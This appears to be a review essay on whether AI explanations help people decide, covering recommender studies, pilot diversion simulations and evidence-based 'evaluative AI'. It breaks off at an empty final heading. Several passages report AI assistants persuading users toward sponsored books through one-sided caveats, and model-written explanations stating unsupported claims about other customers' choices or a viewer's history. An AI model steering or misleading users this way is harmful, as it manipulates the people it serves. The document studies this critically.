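Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommendation. Showing how the system works or spelling out its reasoning does not help by itself. A user can verify a marked route through a maze by following it to the exit, but a list of the facts that counted most towards a prediction allows no such check, since the user can agree that income matters for a loan and still not know whether this borrower will repay. Fok and Weld argue that for most decisions no method of explanation makes the answer verifiable, so they expect explanations to disappoint in most places where people want them.

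The MIT Solve figures fit this reasonably well. Written reasons increased compliance when the screener had nothing definite to check, but not when the application form held the answer. The fit is loose because reasons did not significantly reduce compliance on factual failures, and the published tables do not separate GPT-4's right and wrong rejections within each type.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, which offer a closer comparison, written reasons helped with the law-school logic questions but not in a 100-participant study of visual puzzles. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that participants who read a language model's reasons recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its stated probabilities. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which may take as much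 effort as solving the puzzle.

With 20 people in each group, the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The first version of the paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox". The authors dropped that title in August 2026, and they conclude in the revised abstract that no single form of support works everywhere. The warning in the MIT Solve paper, by contrast, became stronger between 2024 and 2026.

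The results on the logic questions are also difficult for Fok and Weld to explain. Participants reached 55.5% accuracy with explanations written by human experts and 72.5% with the language model's explanations. Readers could check both kinds against the same passages, so something other than whether checking was possible must account for the 17-point gap. Perhaps the model's explanations were easier to follow. That would favour the account that also considers how much work checking takes.

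Both accounts also assume that people will check advice when checking is easy. The students' graduation study by Spillner and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, since most participants overlooked an instruction to choose the wrong answer when the AI agreed with them. People who see no reason to doubt the advice expect no benefit from checking it, even when checking is easy.

### What pooled studies show

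Individual experiments disagree on whether explanations improve decisions. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that, on average, people performed better with explained AI advice than without AI, but no better than with AI predictions given without explanations. The gain came from the advice, as it did in the MIT Solve ratings.

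*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a larger sample, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations had no significant effect.

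That null result shows that explanations do not automatically help. It is consistent both with the view that they do nothing and with the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because if explanations help where checking is easy and mislead where it is hard, their average effect over a mixture of tasks may also be near zero. Telling the two views apart would require grading each experiment by how much work its explanations saved and testing whether the effect varied with that grade.

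Pooled accuracy can also hide a failure to catch wrong advice, as overall accuracy did in the used-car experiment. Experiments published by mid-2023 mostly used highlighted features, similar past cases or simple rules. Few used fluent arguments from a language model like those at MIT Solve, so the average is weak evidence of how such arguments affect people.

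## Consumer recommenders: rating summaries and one-sided descriptions

Shops and streaming services advise people whose own preferences define a good choice. Researchers can't check that choice against a right answer, or at least one that experts can agree on, as they can with a chest X-ray, so they need another way to tell when an explanation has misled someone.

One way to test an explanation is to let people try the item. Sharma and Cosley (2013) showed 237 users music recommendations with social explanations, such as the names of friends who liked the artist. They recorded how likely users were to check out the artist, and then how users rated the artist after hearing several songs. The explanations had some influence on how likely users were to check out an artist, but that likelihood had little correlation with their ratings after listening.

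### Tilting the description of a film

Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, estimated in advance which films each person would like, because watching a film takes too long for most experiments. Their 129 American participants marked which of 400 films they had seen and rated those as liked, neutral or disliked. The researchers then combined votes from three standard recommendation algorithms to rank the films each participant had not seen. Each choice offered three of these films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking. A choice was suboptimal if the participant passed over the film from the top third.

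The explanations used short reasons for liking or disliking each film, such as "action-packed" or "quite corny and unrealistic", which paid workers had picked out of customer reviews. A neutral explanation gave two good points and two bad ones. In the biased trials, one film chosen at random had a 3–1 or 4–0 split in favor of either good or bad points, while the other two kept neutral explanations. The bias therefore came from selecting among reviewers' real opinions. Half the explanations were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and half were prose that Google's PaLM language model had written from the same points.

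| Explanations shown | Chose top film | Chose middle film | Chose bottom film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Neutral for all three | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Top film favourable | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Top film unfavourable | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Middle film favourable | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Middle film unfavourable | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Bottom film favourable | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Bottom film unfavourable | 50% | 29% | 21% |

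Balog and colleagues highlight a 9% fall in choices of the top film when its description was unfavourable, and a rise of almost 19% in choices of the bottom film when its description was favourable. These relative changes amount to about three and six percentage points, and either could be chance, since each biased condition had only about 170 choices. Comparing favourable with unfavourable descriptions of the same film gives firmer evidence. The difference in how often the film was chosen is 12 percentage points for the top and middle films and 17 for the bottom one. Participants made a suboptimal choice 64% of the time when the bottom film had the favourable description, and 50% of the time when it had the unfavourable one.

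The standard for "suboptimal" is weak, however. Without any explanations, participants picked the supposedly best film only 43% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Someone who picks a film from the bottom third may know their own taste better than the algorithms do. This also makes it hard to interpret the effect of the neutral explanations, which seemed to move some choices towards the bottom film. The explanations may have confused people or told them something useful, but we can't tell which because nobody watched the films.

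The lists appear to have swayed people more than the prose did. Averaged over the three films, the gap between favourable and unfavourable descriptions was about 20 points for lists and 7 for prose. Balog and colleagues conclude that their findings hold for both formats, but the prose effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. Readers can see at a glance that four thumbs point the same way, but they have to work out the balance of a sentence. In the graduation experiment by Spillner and colleagues, however, text swayed people at least as much as a chart did.

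### When the assistant wants to sell

PaLM only rephrased the points it received, but current models can choose their own arguments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when a seller asks such models to do this. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book through either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored.

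When the search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chat assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. An assistant instructed to persuade raised it to 61.2%. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

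Attaching caveats to the rival books was the tactic most strongly associated with success, followed by describing those books flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, but it fits the film experiment, in which an unfavourable description of the bottom film steered people to the top one. A display that lists drawbacks is still one-sided if it lists them for only some of the options.

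Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the persuaded participants were genuinely convinced. But many of the books may have suited them about equally well, so being steered left them little worse off. In matters of taste, people's satisfaction with a choice is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered it.

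### Rating summaries as figures of merit

A star rating is harder to slant than a written description. The average, number and spread of ratings are figures of merit for a product, and they stay the same whether or not the site recommends it. A shopper can partly check them by reading the reviews.

Coba, Rook and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations*, measured how people trade these figures off. They showed 182 people, many of them students, 16 pairs of imaginary hotels and asked them to choose on the ratings alone. Five features varied, each between two levels taken from TripAdvisor's ratings of New York hotels. The analysis gives every feature a weight, and the chance of choosing one hotel over another is

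1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the difference between the two hotels' total weights. The last column applies this formula to two hotels that differ in only one feature.

| Feature | Levels compared | Weight | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.3 or 3.7 | 1.18 | 76% |
| Number of ratings | 70 or 20 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Source of ratings | similar users or all users | 0.37 | 59% |
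| Variance (spread) | 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.18 | 54% |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | −1.2 or −0.5 | 0.02 | about 50% |

If people choose between a hotel averaging 4.3 from 20 ratings and one averaging 3.7 from 70, d is 1.18 − 0.89 = 0.29, so about 57% would choose the first and 43% the second. Statistically, the ratings favor the first hotel more clearly than that. If individual ratings have a variance of 1, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1/20 + 1/70), or about 0.25, and the gap of 0.6 is more than twice that. Participants gave the number of ratings more weight than sampling error justifies, perhaps because they took it as a sign of popularity or protection against fake reviews.

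The number of ratings matters less once it is large. *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles* (Coba, Zanker and colleagues, 2018), a related study of films, used counts of up to 2,970 and found that the average rating had more influence than the count. This makes sense because fifty extra ratings add far less information when there are already two thousand than when there are only twenty.

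The hotel study also compared maximisers, who look for the best possible option, with satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. Satisficers gave more weight than maximisers to the number of ratings (1.04 against 0.72) and about the same weight to the average. Given a choice between an average of 4.3 from 20 ratings and 3.7 from 70, about 60% of maximisers and 55% of satisficers would choose the higher average. The six-question test used to classify people was not very reliable, so the true difference may be larger. People who found decisions difficult gave the most weight to the average.

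People preferred ratings from similar users to ratings from everybody, but there are always fewer of them, and the smaller number can reduce a hotel's appeal more than the personalization increases it.

Coba and colleagues suggest building these weights into the recommendation algorithm, so that it ranks equally suitable items by how attractive people find their ratings. The rating summary would then give shoppers a weaker check on the recommendation, because the algorithm would have picked the item partly for those ratings.

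### An average of 4.5 from 10 ratings, or 4.2 from 500

Suppose one hotel averages 4.5 from 10 ratings and another 4.2 from 500. If the variance of the ratings is 1, midway between the two levels in the hotel study, the standard error of each average is √(1/n):

- for 10 ratings, √0.1 = 0.32
- for 500 ratings, √0.002 = 0.04

The standard error of the difference is about 0.32, so the gap of 0.3 is a little less than one standard error. Based on the ratings alone, the first hotel has roughly an 83% chance of still being ahead if everyone rated both.

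That calculation ignores what a traveller knows about hotels in general. Very high averages from few ratings tend to fall as more ratings come in. A common correction adds k imaginary ratings at the average for all hotels, say 4.0:

adjusted average = (4.0 × k + sum of real ratings) ÷ (k + number of real ratings).

The right k is the variance of ratings within a hotel divided by the variance of true averages between hotels. The New York figures suggest a k of about 4. The first hotel then scores (16 + 45)/14 = 4.36 and the second (16 + 2,100)/504 = 4.20. The first ranks higher unless k is above about 16, which would mean that hotels hardly differ in quality.

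So the hotel with ten ratings is probably better, but choosing it is riskier. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 9% chance that its true average is below 4.0, while for the other hotel that chance is almost zero. Its average is also easier to manipulate. If four of its ten ratings are fives from the owner's friends, the other six average only 4.17. A cautious traveller can reasonably book the second hotel, and a summary that showed only the averages would hide the reason.

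### What people like and what helps them choose

Designers often test explanations by asking people what they think of them. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) had 129 volunteers rate explanations for well-known films. ChatGPT drafted the explanations and the researchers edited them. One-sided explanations gave three attractive features, while two-sided ones gave two, followed by "however" and a mild drawback, such as graphic violence.

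| Rating out of 5 | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using such a system | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Understands why the film is recommended | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Has enough information to assess the film | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The last row is surprising because people felt better informed without the warning that a film is violent, even though the warning helps them assess it. One participant reported losing interest immediately whenever an explanation ended on a negative. Ahmad and colleagues treat this loss of interest as a possible drawback of two-sided explanations, and note that always putting the negative last may have exaggerated it. But a viewer who dislikes violence and loses interest in a violent film has made a better choice. The study didn't record choices, so it can't show whether either version helped people choose.

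The published examples also include the claim that a film's features match those of films "you've watched before". The study used no personal data, so this claim had no basis, yet people gave the explanations good marks.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) measured both opinions and choices. Its 529 participants picked one of four instant coffees or hotels that matched their stated preferences equally well. Two of the four options were greener than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations.

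| Explanation of the greener options | Chose a greener option | Change in rated usefulness (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the environment | 51% | – |
| Plain fact, such as recycled packaging | 54% | +0.47 |
| The fact presented as a benefit | 69% | +0.50 |
| The fact with a claim that others chose it | 67% | +0.40 |

People found all three additions about equally useful, but only two of them changed what people chose. Satisfaction with the choice was the same throughout, so a survey of usefulness and satisfaction would have missed the difference between informing people and steering them. Halimeh and colleagues checked that the environmental claims matched the product records, but the prompt included no data on other customers, so Claude's claim that many of them had chosen a product was unsupported.

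Surveys are still common. *From latent factors to language* (2025) asked 326 participants to rate explanations written by a language model for transparency, effectiveness, persuasion, trust and satisfaction, so its measure of effectiveness is also a matter of opinion. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) adds deliberately untruthful explanations and asks participants whether they intend to follow the recommendation. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 124 papers and found that the people tested often did not represent the systems' users.

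### Showing shoppers the trade-offs

Shoppers accept a drawback more easily when they can see what they get in return. Xu (2011), in *Improving the communication interfaces between consumers and online product recommendation agents*, tested a display that shows how product attributes constrain one another as shoppers enter their preferences, before the system recommends anything. For example, a shopper who asks for a lighter laptop might see the price rise. This information describes the market, so it does not depend on which product the system later recommends.

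In this work, which Xu later published with Izak Benbasat and Ronald Cenfetelli, shoppers enjoyed the process more and felt better able to evaluate the products. They spent longer on the trade-offs but were more efficient at choosing a product. A medium level of detail worked best, and showing more trade-offs than that reduced both their enjoyment and their sense that they could evaluate the products.

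One reason may be that trade-offs are unpleasant. *The Influence of Trade-off Difficulty Caused by Preference Elicitation Methods* treats trade-off difficulty as a negative emotion that arises when reaching one goal blocks another. A display can spare shoppers that feeling by hiding the conflict, but the laptop they buy will still involve the trade-off. Xu again mainly measured perceptions, so the benefit to the quality of purchases is less certain than the benefit to how shopping feels.

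### From taste to decisions with a right answer

The finding most likely to carry over is that selecting which true statements to show people can change their choices. The gap between how much people like an explanation and how much it helps them probably carries over too, as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests.

The effects may be smaller for professionals, who have more to lose and usually know more than people choosing a film. The film choosers had little at stake and three tolerable options, so a small influence could decide their choice. However, written reasons also swayed expert screeners at MIT Solve on matters of judgement.

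Rating studies also assume that strengths make up for weaknesses, so a high enough average compensates for a small number of ratings. This is reasonable for a hotel but not for a probe, because gentle braking does not compensate for heating that destroys it. Many measures used to compare options in operational planning have similar hard limits, so a single overall score would be dangerous there, however well it predicted people's choices.

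The arithmetic of small samples also applies to the recommender's own accuracy. A system that has been right in 9 of 10 cases has a higher observed accuracy than one that has been right in 420 of 500. But the 95% range for its true accuracy is about 60% to 98%, compared with 80% to 87% for the other. A user who sees only "90% accurate" cannot tell how uncertain that figure is.

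## Pilots choosing where to land: information on each option

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport. They compare airports much as travellers compare hotels, by reading along rows of figures, though some of these figures have hard limits. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose where to divert in a flight simulator and varied how much of the comparison the computer did for them.

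### The airport table

A tablet beside the simulator showed a map of nearby airports and a table with a row for each. The columns held figures of merit, including flying time, fuel left on arrival, crosswind, braking conditions on the runway, and stop margin (the length of runway left once the aircraft has stopped). Pilots could sort by any column. A side box showed the raw runway data, weather reports and official notices for a chosen airport, so pilots could check many of the figures against the source data.

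The "AI" that recommended airports was a formula that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand. It scored each airport on every criterion, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. Falling short of a criterion lowered the score more than exceeding it raised the score, which makes it harder, but still possible, for an airport that fails a hard limit to outrank one that meets it. Suppose all weights are equal, and an airport loses 3 points for each unit of shortfall and gains 1 for each unit of surplus. An airport one unit short on crosswind and four units over on fuel scores +1, beating one that exactly meets both criteria and scores 0. Any factor missing from the table has no effect on the score, however serious it is.

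Each pilot used one of four versions of the system:

| Version | Normal flight | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table only |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table ranked by the AI, with up to three airports recommended and weak points in yellow or red |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems in yellow or red | Same table, with colours adjusted to the emergency and no recommendation |
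| Both | As in continuous support | As in recommendations |

The figures stayed the same whatever the AI recommended. But the colours and the ranking came from the same preset criteria, so a row without red was not independent support for recommending that airport. Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria. Some relaxed them until their favourite airport ranked first, then took the ranking as confirmation even though they had caused it. One pilot tried this but could not get his favourite to rank first, which made him reconsider.

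### Three emergencies

The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flying hours. All faced the same three emergencies in the same order. Zhang and colleagues had first discussed the scenarios with four other pilots, because most diversions have no single right answer.

In the first scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. The AI recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice meant to build trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The AI recommended Casablanca, which Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist because the four advisers had preferred Faro or Tenerife. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and 31 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI help. The scenario therefore provided little evidence about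 how pilots treat advice they dislike.

Only the third scenario tested over-reliance. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Every other flight bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The table had no column for traffic. The researchers had told pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and if a pilot asked about traffic, they said Hanover was running out of room.

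| Version (8 pilots each) | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues counted choosing Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliance. Compared with the baseline, over-reliance increased significantly only in the version with recommendations alone (one-sided p = 0.02), and that result would narrowly fail a standard correction for three comparisons. The last column shows a smaller difference. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, so the number who considered traffic fell from five to two with recommendations, which could be chance.

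The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is even weaker. The same test gives a p of about 0.30 for six pilots against four, and about 0.16 for six against three. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) still reports that continuous support "led to less overreliance", and *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) repeats the finding.

Four of the eight pilots with continuous support chose Hanover although the system never recommended it to them, and the colours may explain why. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking graded "medium to good", which the system marked in red. Baseline pilots saw the same grade without the colour and dismissed it in a few words or passed over it. Many pilots with the coloured table also considered the braking uncritical, but found the red hard to ignore. Unlike the novices in the Mars landing task, who needed shading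 to read the charts at all, these pilots could already interpret the braking grade, and colouring it by a crude threshold made them interpret it less well.

### Decision times

Zhang and colleagues timed each decision from the moment the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster than the baseline group, those with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. The three AI versions did not differ significantly.

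In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference is significant only at a lenient threshold (p = 0.073). The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with one kind of support, since pilots in a hurry mostly checked only the nearest airport. When Hamburg closed, there was no time pressure, and decision times did not differ clearly between groups.

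Recommendations alone were thus no faster than continuous support, because pilots spent time checking them. But the measured times excluded any time pilots spent with the table before the emergency. Continuous support may move work to a quieter part of the flight without reducing the total, which would still help a crew a lot when a passenger is dying.

### Reasoning forward and backward

Many airlines teach a decision routine called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, a pause, then decision, execution and check. A pilot who reasons forward follows that order, starting with the weather, the fuel and the state of the aircraft and ending with a choice of airport. A pilot who reasons backward starts with the recommended airport and looks for something wrong with it. That pilot can notice a short runway, because the table lists runways, but is less likely to notice a problem like the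 traffic at Hanover, which comes to mind only when a pilot thinks about the situation as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues had the pilots think aloud and sorted what they said into patterns. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations alone began with the airports the AI had suggested, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared earlier in the flight. Six of the eight with both kinds of support treated the recommendation as confirmation of an airport they already had in mind. When Hamburg closed, three pilots with recommendations alone set the AI's suggestions aside and worked out their own options. Only two pilots with recommendations alone thought of the traffic, and both were among these three.

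If this account is right, figures of merit should appear before the recommendation, while the user still has time to assess the options. The pilots with recommendations had the same columns as everyone else, but first saw them already ranked. The best test of timing is to compare recommendations alone with both kinds of support, because the two displays were identical once the emergency began. Pilots who had used the table beforehand chose Hanover less often (three versus six), thought of traffic more often (five versus two) and decided faster in the medical emergency. All three differences are in the predicted direction, but none is significant at the usual level.

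Early information also has to fit the emergency that follows. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, and the aircraft moved so far in that time that pilots had to reassess their situation. Most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing before Hamburg closed, but then found that they had plenty of time and needed an airport near their passengers' destination. In both cases the preparation lost much of its value, and Zhang and colleagues found that pilots tended to go back to reasoning from the recommendation.

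Continuous support helps users form a judgement but doesn't make them commit to it, whereas separation has them record a judgement without help. Several pilots proposed combining the two by holding back recommendations until they had decided. One compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak first "so that there is redundancy".

Medical emergencies may suit the same approach because information keeps arriving. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that participants used the running summary of the patient's condition to spot abnormal findings and check their own logic. The AI often receives new information no sooner than the medical team does, so it has little chance to prepare a recommendation in advance.

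### What the pilots asked about the figures

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that what helped most was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places, which even the baseline table provided. Seventeen liked recommendations or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All accepted the coloured hints in principle, though seven stressed that the colours had to make sense.

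The pilots' questions were mostly about definitions. Seventeen asked what the system took into account: whether flying time included the approach, whether fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin allowed for damage to the aircraft. Only three asked why the AI had recommended a particular airport. Experts can use a figure of merit without an explanation of the algorithm, but they need to know what the figure measures. A stop margin calculated for working brakes could mislead a pilot whose brakes have failed, because the pilot can't tell from the number alone that it assumes working brakes.

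Six pilots found the full table overwhelming. One objected to seeing visibility listed for airports where it was excellent, since it could not affect the choice. Others suggested marking airports only as suitable or unsuitable. This resembles the constraint-based displays described by Friesen (2022), which show helicopter pilots the limits on their actions, such as terrain, bad weather or a minimum safe altitude, and let them choose within those limits. Marking an airport only as suitable would reduce clutter, but it would also hide how close the airport comes to each limit.

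### Limits of the simulated cockpit

Each version had only eight pilots, and each pilot made one decision in which the AI's advice was seriously flawed. The pilots flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots, and a second pilot might well have mentioned the traffic. They also lacked some of the maps and calculators they use at work.

Two other features of the experiment could have affected the choice of Hanover. Pilots who asked which airports the company preferred were told Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so Hanover had support from a source other than the AI. The sound recommendation of Paris also always came first, so the experiment can't show what pilots would do after an early mistake by the system.

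The pilots' expertise also limits how far the results apply. Seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group avoided Hanover using only a table, because they knew which figures mattered and what the table left out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that less expert users may need more guidance towards the important information.

### Helicopter pilots and a false alarm

Expertise protects users less when a system gives an order. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) reports a test of 12 US Army helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator with an extra warning display. Its scripted messages had six levels of detail, from a general diagnosis to instructions for recovery. Pilots found the display more helpful as the detail increased to the third level, but no more helpful after that. At the sixth level, where the display recommended or ordered an action,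 they were less likely to feel that it had sped up their decisions.

In the last of 14 failures, engine 1 was losing power, but the display showed the pilot a false message that engine 2 had a broken drive shaft and should be shut down. Engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. At first glance, the engine speed readings fitted the message, but the torque readings (the turning force from each engine) contradicted it.

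Five pilots disregarded the display and followed the correct procedure. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the display but noticed the conflict and recovered. One reduced power on the good engine, then stopped and landed without resolving the problem. All 12 had handled a similar failure correctly earlier in the session, so they knew what the readings meant. In the failure just before this one, the display had correctly warned them of a danger that their ordinary instruments could not show, which may have made them more likely to believe it.

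Every pilot saw the same false message, so the test can't show whether a less forceful or less detailed one would have done less harm. It does show that accurate figures in plain view may not be enough to prevent harm when an expert gets a false command under pressure.

### Judging an automated descent plan

Pilots choosing an airport compare options that already exist. Planning an emergency descent is harder because each action changes the effect of the next, so pilots can't judge a plan by checking its steps one at a time. For example, a steep descent can increase the aircraft's speed, which widens its next turn and changes where it lines up with the runway.

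Pritchett's second study, with airline pilots in a simulator, tested an aid that predicted the flight path a plan would produce. In 6 of 72 runs, pilots failed to establish a stable approach to the runway. A version that only checked plans the pilots had entered worsened their performance and increased their workload. This result is the best evidence here against relying on forward support alone. When people can't produce a decent plan in the time available, asking them to work one out and then checking it adds to their burden. Pritchett concluded that a useful aid must suggest safe flight paths, but also cited an earlier flight-planning study in which faulty information from the system led roughly 40% of pilots to choose poor plans.

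Pilots would then have to recognise a bad suggestion, a skill that *Empirical evaluations of pilot planning behavior in emergency situations* (2001) tested. Under time pressure, pilots shown a mixture of accurate and inaccurate emergency descent plans did little better than chance at judging their accuracy. Contextual details, such as the reason for a critical action or the steps that had to follow a particular order, improved some aspects of their reasoning about the plans, which is useful but does not necessarily mean they could identify the bad ones.

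More explanation can also make pilots less likely to look for faults. In tests of NASA's automated flight planners, pilots who received fuller explanations trusted the recommendations more, agreed with them more often and felt less need to check other options. Checking less saves time when the plan is sound, but at Hanover only the pilots who looked beyond the recommendation thought of the traffic.

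## Evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation

A pilot who starts from a recommended airport tends to look for faults in that one option. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out. In this design, called evaluative AI, the user names a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the system returns the evidence for and against it. The user can then name another, and decides without learning which one the system would have picked.

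Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible categories. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

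Miller argues that a recommendation with an explanation invites either blind acceptance or dismissal. The explanation normally covers only what favours the recommended option and what counts against the others. Users who find it convincing have no reason to look further, and the rest get no help in judging the other options. He attributes both errors to fixation, or looking for evidence on one hypothesis and neglecting the rest. He thinks that making users wait for the recommendation, or give their own answer before seeing it, doesn't solve this, because the system still justifies only its own choice.

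Miller also draws on research into how experts decide, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to support that second step. Miller recommends it for rare, fairly serious decisions that leave time to explore. He accepts that a recommendation may be better for decisions made in bulk or in a hurry.

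### Weight of evidence

The system needs some way to calculate how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed a measure from information theory:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false).

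Suppose that 60% of lesions of one type bleed, compared with 20% of all others. The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.10, is the weight of the evidence. Bleeding multiplies the odds of the diagnosis by 3, so even odds become 3:1, a probability of 75%. If only one lesion in ten is of this type, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. A display that shows the weights without the starting odds can therefore make a rare disease look likely.

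The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a designer can draw the findings as bars, positive for support and negative for opposition. If a second finding is half as common with this type of lesion as without it, its weight is −0.69. The total is 0.41, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1.

Adding weights in this way assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose that a lesion bleeds exactly when it has a scab, so the scab adds no information. A system that treats the two as independent will count the same evidence twice:

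| Findings, each with a ratio of 3 | Odds if independent | Odds if they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| Two | 9 to 1 (90%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| Three | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |

The remedy is to calculate the second weight among cases that already have the first finding. Every lesion that bleeds also has a scab, whatever its type, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0.

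With three or more hypotheses, the sum of the weights can be wrong even when the findings are independent within each hypothesis. Suppose a house's price is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and a good kitchen and a fireplace each occur in 10% of low-priced houses, 50% of medium-priced ones and 90% of high-priced ones. Each feature also occurs in 50% of the houses that are not medium-priced, so each has a weight of zero for "medium". But both features occur together in 25% of medium-priced houses and 41% of the others, so together they are evidence against "medium", which neither bar shows.

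### House prices with and without a prediction

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence to test the proposal. They asked 302 people from the United States, Britain and Australia to judge whether the prices of 12 American houses were low, medium or high. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points of likelihood among the three prices. The evidence came from a simple statistical model that treated the six facts as independent, although old houses, for example, probably lack air conditioning more often than new ones. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

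One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. The third could view the evidence on all three prices but saw no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, price unnamed | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
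| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

For the two groups that saw no prediction, "reliance" means only that their answer matched the model's. Showing the evidence on all three prices cut over-reliance by about 21 points, raised under-reliance by about 7, and took no longer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability participants gave that their answer was right and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third group's lead is statistically significant, but it could come from more correct answers or from less confidence in wrong ones. All three scores are also poor, since someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25.

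Another 95 people did the task and explained their choices. Those who could compare all three prices used the evidence most and noticed when two prices had similar support. Those who saw evidence for an unnamed price tended to ignore that evidence and rely on the facts about the house.

Participants could usually infer the model's prediction from the bars, so leaving it out did not remove the model's influence. For one house, the bars showed only evidence in favor of "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Participants could check the house's age, but not the weight the model gave it.

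### Explanations without a recommendation, and what people learn

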